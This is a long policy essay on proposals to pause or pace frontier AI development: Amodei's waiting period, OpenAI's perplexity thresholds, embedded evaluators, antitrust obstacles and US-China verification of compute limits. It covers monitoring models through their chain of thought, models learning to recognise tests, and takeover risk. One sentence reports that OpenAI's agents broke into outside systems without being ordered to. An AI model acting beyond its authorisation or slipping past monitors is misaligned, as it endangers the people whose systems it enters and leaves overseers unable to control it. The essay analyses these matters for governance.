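Amodei's second essay outlines a law with five elements, which Common Dreams summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

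The wait, a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule, is the most concrete of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker, and would let a qualified agency extend it. With a 60-day wait, a chain of models that each helped build the next could grow by only about six models a year, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast AI research became.

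OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass the first capability threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models, since OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

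Altman called this "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, Mint reports. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify one of those details, where the first limit would be.

A waiting period can run out before anyone has made the model safe, unless an agency extends it. A threshold keeps the pause in place until the safeguards are ready, but if nobody can produce them, the pause becomes indefinite and the pressure to abandon it grows every month.

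### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Trigger | Metric | Verifier | Enforcer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | A model fails a test | Tests for dangerous capabilities | The developer or a shared auditor | Public pressure, a contract or the law | Participating developers, or all under a law |
| Employee statement (July 2026) | None | To be developed | To be developed | None | International |
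| Amodei's plan (September 2026) | For companies to agree | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Companies, with government support | Democratic countries first |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | None for slowing down | Each company's own | Internal team and outside evaluator | Company boards | Six companies |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | A new frontier model or a safety threshold | Risk assessments and tests | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Government | US frontier developers |
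| OpenAI's proposal (November 2026) | A capability threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Unnamed | Unnamed | All frontier developers |

OpenAI has the most specific metric but names no one to enforce the limits. Amodei would have the government enforce limits and evaluators check compliance, but the thresholds in his fifth principle need a measure of capability. A law could combine OpenAI's metric with Amodei's division of roles. Without such a law, the companies would have to rely on evaluators to detect a breach and on each other to respond.

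### What embedded evaluators can see

An evaluator who tests only finished models can miss what happens during training. Amodei suggests placing evaluators inside AI companies, much as government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. An embedded evaluator could see when a training run began, whether the company had followed its own safety rules and how it had handled an incident.

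Anthropic has partly done this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design).

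METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has a narrower assignment than METR and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also developing a middle tier for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without permission.

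The right to publish matters as much as access in an agreement between rivals, because an evaluator that finds a breach but cannot reveal it cannot protect the other companies. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to be lenient. Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access was excellent but has only partly survived, because companies do have intellectual property to protect.

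### A worked example: three companies and one limit

Three imaginary companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree not to pass a capability threshold until they can monitor models beyond it. They measure capability by perplexity, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each token that actually comes next, the tester takes the logarithm of its probability and drops the minus sign. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, and a lower average means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published scores correspond to these probabilities:

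| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next range of concern | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown new capabilities |

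Small improvements in score have accompanied large changes in what models can do, although nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. The three companies choose 0.70, so a model goes beyond the limit when its score falls below that number.

#### Measuring the models

OpenAI measured its scores itself on its internal code, which outsiders cannot check (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Alder, Birch and Cedar therefore need a common test. They ask an outside evaluator to write text and code that none of their models has seen, and to keep it secret.

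Even on the same test, scores can be misleading because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models predict a file of one million characters equally well, with logarithms totaling 175,000 for each. Alder's software splits the file into 250,000 tokens, for an average of 0.70 per token. Birch's splits it into 200,000 longer tokens, for an average of 0.875. Alder appears to have reached the limit, while Birch appears far from it. The evaluator can correct this by dividing each total by the number of characters, which gives 0.175 for both models. The companies can restate their limit per character too.

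Differences in training data are harder to correct. If Cedar trains mostly on code, its model will do well on a test made of code even if it is weaker on other text. The evaluator can include many kinds of text, but someone has to decide how much each kind should count. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that companies can compare their scores directly.

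A more serious weakness is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining. Pachocki admits that teaching a model to reason before it answers can greatly increase its abilities without improving its perplexity score. According to Zvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would hardly have restrained OpenAI during those years. The three companies therefore add tests of hacking and AI research, and agree to stop at whichever limit a model reaches first.

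Later limits would be hard to set. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, improving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and improving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Limits at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger leaps in ability.

The great advantage of perplexity for an agreement is that developers can measure it throughout pretraining, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after building it. If Birch sees its model's score fall to 0.71, it can save the model and stop training before passing the limit.

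#### Checking the companies and their safeguards

Evaluators inside each company run the common test on saved versions of its models. They can do this without knowing a model's architecture, so access like METR's might be enough. They also compare the company's computing records with its declared projects. If Birch has used 100 units of compute and its projects account for only 80, it has to explain the other 20. This check would miss an undisclosed data centre unless chip purchase records or an employee revealed it.

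The evaluators tell the other companies only whether Birch is within the limits, not its exact score. This keeps commercially sensitive information private. It may also be safer, since Armstrong and colleagues found that companies sometimes cut precautions when they learned how close their rivals were.

Before Birch passes the limit, it has to show that it can monitor the new model. Many developers now monitor models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki suggests that developers might have to invent a replacement for this method before going further. The evaluators could insert 200 forbidden actions into records of the model's work and require Birch's monitors to find at least 198. But Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, so a good result might not show how well the monitors would work in ordinary use.

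#### Responding to a violation

One week, an evaluator finds that Birch has continued training to a score of 0.68 without approval. The evaluator repeats the measurement on a second set of texts, because a small error could otherwise end the agreement. The second measurement confirms the result, so Birch has ten days to stop using the model and return to the last permitted version.

If Birch refuses, the evaluator informs Alder and Cedar, which may then resume training. Birch keeps any lead it gained before they found out, but they no longer have to stay paused while it extends that lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of rivals resuming can keep companies pacing. Alder and Cedar should avoid organising a boycott of Birch, since that could create a separate antitrust problem.

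The evaluators may also face a less obvious case, in which Birch's score stays at 0.72 but new reasoning methods push its model past the hacking limit, and Birch says the hacking test was faulty. OpenAI accepts that applying common standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The companies therefore need to decide in advance who will settle such disputes, because the agreement will fail as soon as the stakes are high if each company interprets the limits for itself.

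### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. AI developers compete largely by offering better models sooner, so if they agree to wait, their customers get those models later. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can reach the market.

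A good motive may not be enough to defend such an agreement. In a 1978 case, an American society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it depended on competition itself being unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition made AI dangerous, though they might distinguish a narrow safety standard from a general limit on competition.

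On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July employee statement as an early sign of coordination.

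The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, but they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Slowing down alone carries the least legal risk, though it also hurts a company the most. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. A detailed contract like the one between Alder, Birch and Cedar would be much easier to prove.

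Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied this conflict in 2021, mainly under European competition law. They found that several forms of cooperation that could make AI safer might conflict with the law, and that developers could reduce the risk by designing it carefully. Their work is relevant to American companies too, because a waiver from Washington would not protect them in Europe.

### Three ways around the problem

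#### Guidance from the agencies

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, can explain which kinds of cooperation they are unlikely to challenge, as they did in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the 2014 statement as a useful model for sharing technical warnings about AI, but the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

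Under general guidelines in place from 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that share. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and the agencies asked for advice on new ones in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

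Officials have since been sceptical of a special exemption but open to cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested in the autumn that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also describe a plan to the department through its business review process, and the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan.

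Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, agrees that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). These assurances are most useful for sharing test methods or reporting incidents, and less so for a joint delay, because the purpose of that agreement is to restrict competition. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowing was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

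Guidance is also limited because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop customers from suing, as the September lawsuit shows.

#### An exemption from Congress

Congress could protect the companies from private lawsuits as well. In his September essay, Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

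A narrow waiver might let companies discuss capability thresholds in front of a government official and publish the results. A broad exemption could also protect conversations that helped them keep prices high or delay products for commercial reasons. Congress could reduce that danger by listing the permitted subjects, excluding prices and customers, and making the exemption expire after a few years.

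Altman said OpenAI could begin work on common safety requirements without a waiver, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Neither remark settles whether the companies could legally agree not to train new models before a set date.

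#### A rule that binds everyone

A law can avoid the problem. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period on every frontier developer, each company would comply on its own, without needing a promise from its rivals. Companies can also campaign together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that benefit them.

A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not coordinating should therefore be able to say whether it would support a common rule. The main difficulty would then be persuading Congress and the president to adopt one.

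### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this. He said the company was spreading fear to win favourable rules, and that state regulation was damaging start-ups.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has a related suspicion. He said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies want to keep competitors out. Safety rules can keep competitors out even when nobody intends it. If the required safeguards cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.5 percent of its revenue, while one with $500 million pays 10 percent.

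A capability limit has the opposite effect at first, because it stops the leaders while smaller companies below the limit catch up. Once a smaller company reaches the limit, it has to pay for the same safeguards. The government could help by sharing monitoring tools or paying for some of the testing. It should not exempt small companies from the limit, because a very capable model is no safer when a small company develops it.

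Some of Amodei's requests also run against Anthropic's commercial interests. Zvi quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stronger safety laws and that compliance with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying only to protect itself would probably ask for the reverse. So capture is less likely to be the whole explanation, though a company can sincerely propose a rule that also favours it. Ferguson's objection is strongest against companies that want both new rules and an exemption, and a legal rule that applied to every company would make the exemption largely unnecessary.

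### Who should set the limits?

Some critics object mainly to who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said the rules for AI cannot be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The lead lawyer in the September lawsuit made a similar complaint about private agreements between powerful companies.

OpenAI partly agrees, since it says society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. But a private agreement would leave the early decisions to the companies, including the first limit, the tests and the choice of evaluator. A government could make these decisions instead, publish its reasons, and let smaller developers and the public comment before a limit took effect.

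Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks government control creates its own danger. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that could extend a 90-day wait without limit could impose a pause without declaring one. Congress could require the agency to give evidence for each extension, limit the number of extensions and allow companies to appeal to a court. These restrictions would make abuse harder but would also slow the agency's response to a real danger.

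### Is a collective slowdown necessary?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together, pointing to Meta's own delay of a Muse model. The White House Accord reflects a similar view. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal.

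Individual responsibility works well when a company bears most of the harm it causes. If a faulty model drives away customers, its developer has a strong reason to fix it, but that incentive is weaker when the harm falls on everyone. In Gan's model, each of three companies counted only a third of the danger it created and feared losing the prize if it delayed alone. Some of Zuckerberg's own senior staff seem to recognise this pressure. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July statement.

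The disagreement depends partly on how much time safety work needs. Companies have shown that they can stop some of their work for several weeks without an agreement. Zuckerberg may be right if a few weeks per model are enough, but no company has yet shown that it would wait alone for the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind.

Other critics think even a collective slowdown would be too weak. Under the ban Sanders and Casar propose, a company could not continue just because a fixed waiting period had ended. A threshold is closer to their position than a waiting period, provided the threshold holds until the developer can show that it can control its system.

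### Developers outside the agreement

Alder, Birch and Cedar could keep every promise and still lose their lead to a fourth company. If they are seven months ahead when they stop at the limit, and that company continues at the same pace, it will reach the limit in seven months, or somewhat later if it had relied on distillation.

The three companies could agree to review the agreement after five months, or whenever an outsider comes within a set distance of the limit. If an outsider publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, the evaluator can download the model and measure its perplexity without anyone's permission. This would give the companies a fairly cheap warning, but it would miss models the outsider kept private.

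An exit clause is also risky, because if the agreement ends as soon as an outsider comes close to catching up, the companies may resume at full speed just as the models become most dangerous. They could instead invite the outsider to join on the same terms, or allow themselves only enough progress to stay level with it. An American outsider would also have to obey any federal law on pacing.

A Chinese developer would not join such a slowdown, and China has had little reason to see the American proposals as an invitation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei's September essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". American companies could still agree on a delay shorter than their lead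 over Chinese developers, but a longer one would probably require an agreement between the two governments.

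## Can the United States, China and other governments still agree?

If American developers slow down for longer than their lead lasts, China will have to slow down too or it will overtake them. Many American officials and executives think China would refuse, or would agree and then cheat. Their argument has four premises:

1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States.
2. China would not slow down in return.
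3. If China promised to slow down and cheated, the United States could not detect it.
4. Losing the race would be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.

They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can. The argument needs only one of the two middle premises. If China openly refuses, it doesn't matter whether anyone could catch it cheating, and if nobody could catch it, a Chinese promise would be worth little. The argument also needs both the claim about China's goal and the claim that losing would be worse. Even if all four premises are true, they do not rule out a delay shorter than the American lead.

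### Is China racing for the same goal?

The goal that worries Americans is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, or the superintelligence that might follow. Some people think AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. *Against racing to AGI* says a country is racing only if its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI first. A country can have a large and ambitious AI industry without racing in this sense.

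There is some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. A 2017 national plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal. But the "AI Plus" policy that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 is mainly about using AI across the economy. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

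China's chip purchases also suggest that its government doesn't expect superintelligence within a few years, since a government that did would presumably want every chip it could get. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The low orders could also mean that China cares more about independence from American suppliers than about speed, or that it expects Washington to cut off the supply again.

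So the premise fits some Chinese companies better than it fits the Chinese government. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders became convinced that an American company was about to reach superintelligence.

### Would China slow down in return?

Chinese officials often say they want to cooperate. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China and the United States needed to work together on developing and governing AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September he called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and asked for a central role for the United Nations (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

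Chinese officials also complain about exclusion. In November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers (El Balad, *الصين*).

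In these statements, China asks for access to technology and a say in the rules, but it does not offer to hold back Chinese developers. China also gives up little by making them, because a country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence.

China has accepted two narrow limits on how armed forces use AI. In 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither limit would slow AI training.

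Some American experts doubt that China would go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A freeze at current levels would keep China in second place, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

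Still, nobody has tested whether China would reciprocate, because the United States has not offered a limit for it to match. Before the UN General Assembly in September, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. According to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026), neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea. If not endorsing it proved that China would never accept limits, it would prove the same about the United States.

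### Could China cheat without anyone noticing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Specialised chips are much easier to count, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, along with enough electricity for a small city. Most proposals for an international agreement would therefore limit computing power.

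One of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Smaller groups of chips can be ignored because they would take years to do 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training, so sixteen of them would need almost five years.

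#### Counting chips

Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. They could later pick chips from the register at random and ask to see them. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly moved 1 percent of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

The United States already counts some chip exports. According to The Next Web, the licences it approved in May 2026 limit China to buying at most half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, and each shipment must pass a check.

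A register misses chips that nobody declared. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If 1 percent of those 140,000 were H100s in one hidden building, they could reach the draft treaty's limit in about three weeks. China also makes its own AI chips, so a complete count would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

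#### Locating chips

A server at a known place can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. In 2025, Nvidia built optional software that estimates location from such delays.

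This method would miss chips that are switched off or too old to have the feature, and someone might copy a chip's secret key to another device. It also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips, and the method would correctly locate those chips in Malaysia.

#### Monitoring data centres

Satellite images can show large data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines. Epoch AI already uses them, along with building permits, to follow the construction of the largest data centres. A hidden site would need to be small, underground or disguised.

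It is much harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing, because training and serving customers can use the same chips and similar amounts of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways for states to check on one another. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A monitoring device might, for example, record the traffic between chips, since pretraining usually moves huge amounts of data among thousands of them. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

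Newer training methods make AI development harder to monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Developers can also divide the work among distant sites. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model on computers spread around the world. If frontier developers could do the same at a much larger scale, monitoring only the largest data centers would no longer be enough.

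#### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre could compare its records with its power use, interview staff and repeat a randomly chosen part of a training run to see whether it gave the declared result. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot without seeing a model's architecture. But Anthropic chose METR, and neither the United States nor China would choose the other's inspectors, because each would suspect them of spying.

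Inspectors would also miss research that needs few chips. A better algorithm gets more out of each calculation, so a small team that found one could make a model trained below the computing limit as dangerous as one trained above it. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, but checking what scientists are thinking about is far harder than checking a data centre.

#### How good does verification have to be?

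Inspectors only have to catch the important violations, early enough for the other side to respond. If China were seven months behind the United States and secretly broke a freeze, inspections that reliably found the cheating within three months would leave the United States still four months ahead when it resumed development.

China could probably hide a violation of a strict treaty today, especially a treaty that limited research. But it would struggle to hide a data centre the size of the largest American ones, even from current detection methods. How much governments can improve detection depends partly on whether they start building better tools before they need them.

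### Would losing be worse than the added danger?

The answer depends on how much danger racing adds and how much it improves the chance of winning. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, racing adds 35 percentage points to the risk of an AI takeover, compared with good regulation. For a leader who thought Chinese dominance would be half as bad as a takeover, racing would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of Chinese dominance by more than 70 points. If racing added 2 points of risk, a cut of more than 4 points would be enough.

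Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interests of even a country that is likely to win. They say that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that winning may be worth less than those supporters think, and that there are better alternatives.

#### More dangerous than it looks

They list five catastrophes that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

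- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Someone uses AI that works as intended to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they all collapse.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems because competition rewards it.

These rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. If racing added an independent 3 percent chance of each, it would add about a 14 percent chance of at least one.

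Supporters of racing can fairly reply that several of these dangers exist at any speed. A dictator could misuse AGI whether it took five years to build or twenty, so only the extra risk from building it faster is a reason not to race.

Another reply is that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and to use as an assistant. If so, slowing AI also slows the work that makes it safe. This is a strong objection to stopping for decades at a low level of capability, but a weaker one to pausing now, because researchers still have plenty to learn from the models they already have. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI used its existing agents to find serious flaws.

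#### Winning may not bring dominance

Winning the race would be less valuable if rivals could catch up or defend themselves. Some people fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or block all its missiles, leaving the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rivals might also catch up by using spies to steal the winner's technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses both possibilities and adds that the United States might race and still lose.

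The best reply is that AI may speed up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace. Sceptics answer that a country would still need time to turn ideas into working factories and weapons. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even a false belief that AI will bring dominance can be dangerous, because a government that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack first.

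#### Better alternatives

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the other side were certain to race. They find such certainty implausible and think countries can influence one another through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

Current events weaken this part of their case most. Trump opposes limits, China has offered none, and the experts who follow the talks expect little from them. But even without a full treaty, the United States could choose not to race. It could give up part of its lead to work on safety while it found out what China would accept.

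### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a third option that needs neither a race nor an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept permanent domination. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run with a cyberattack. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. A country that knows its rivals can do this has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both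 would be destroyed.

The threat to a rival's data centres is attractive because it works without trust. Data centres are large, expensive and easy to damage, and each side needs only the means to damage the other's.

Its main weakness is that nobody can say when to attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run that will produce superintelligence looks much like one that won't. A country that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary data centre, but if it waits too long, its rival may already have copied the finished model somewhere else. Fast self-improvement would make this worse by shortening the time between the first clear warning and the point when it is too late for an attack to work.

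Accidents add to the danger. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking. If both governments were already prepared for sabotage, either could mistake an escaped agent for the start of an attack.

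The threat of sabotage might still make an agreement easier to reach. A government that fears an attack on its data centres has a good reason to let inspectors confirm that the centres are harmless.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters think the controls would give the United States more leverage in a negotiation. They argue that with fewer chips, Chinese developers would progress more slowly, and the longer American lead would give American developers more time to slow down safely. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese limits. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks.

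Critics say the controls convince China that Washington wants to hold it back, so Beijing will see any proposed slowdown as part of the same effort. China objected to American restrictions at the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in 2024 (24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*).

The same thing happened around the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to close the rental loophole by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China also has ways to apply pressure. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to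 the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Controls can also lose their value as a bargaining tool. If Chinese companies learn to manage without American chips, an offer to sell them more will win fewer concessions, and the United States will know less about how many chips China has. The small number of H200 orders may be an early sign of this, although Bessent believes Chinese chips are many years behind.

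The prospects for agreement also depend on how the United States uses its export controls. It eased some of them around the May summit, while China suspended its restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Trump has since suggested selling China more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. The two governments can therefore ease restrictions in exchange for each other's concessions, but so far they have done so for commercial reasons, and neither has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AI.

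Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). That would probably help the two sides discuss accidents, but it would make limits on computing power harder to negotiate, because such an agreement would involve counting chips.

### What the two governments have agreed

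It is easy to overestimate the progress of diplomacy, because officials use the word "cooperation" for very different things. Governments can talk about risks, tell each other about incidents or limit what their developers build. In early December 2026 they were talking, had agreed in principle to report incidents and had not begun to negotiate limits:

| Arrangement | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
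|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | One session held in September; no public confirmation of the next |
| US-China incident channel | Warn the other side of serious incidents | Agreed in September; no published rules |
| Understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Spoken agreement; no announced way to check it |
| Manchester Compact | Set common safety principles | British proposal for November 2027 |
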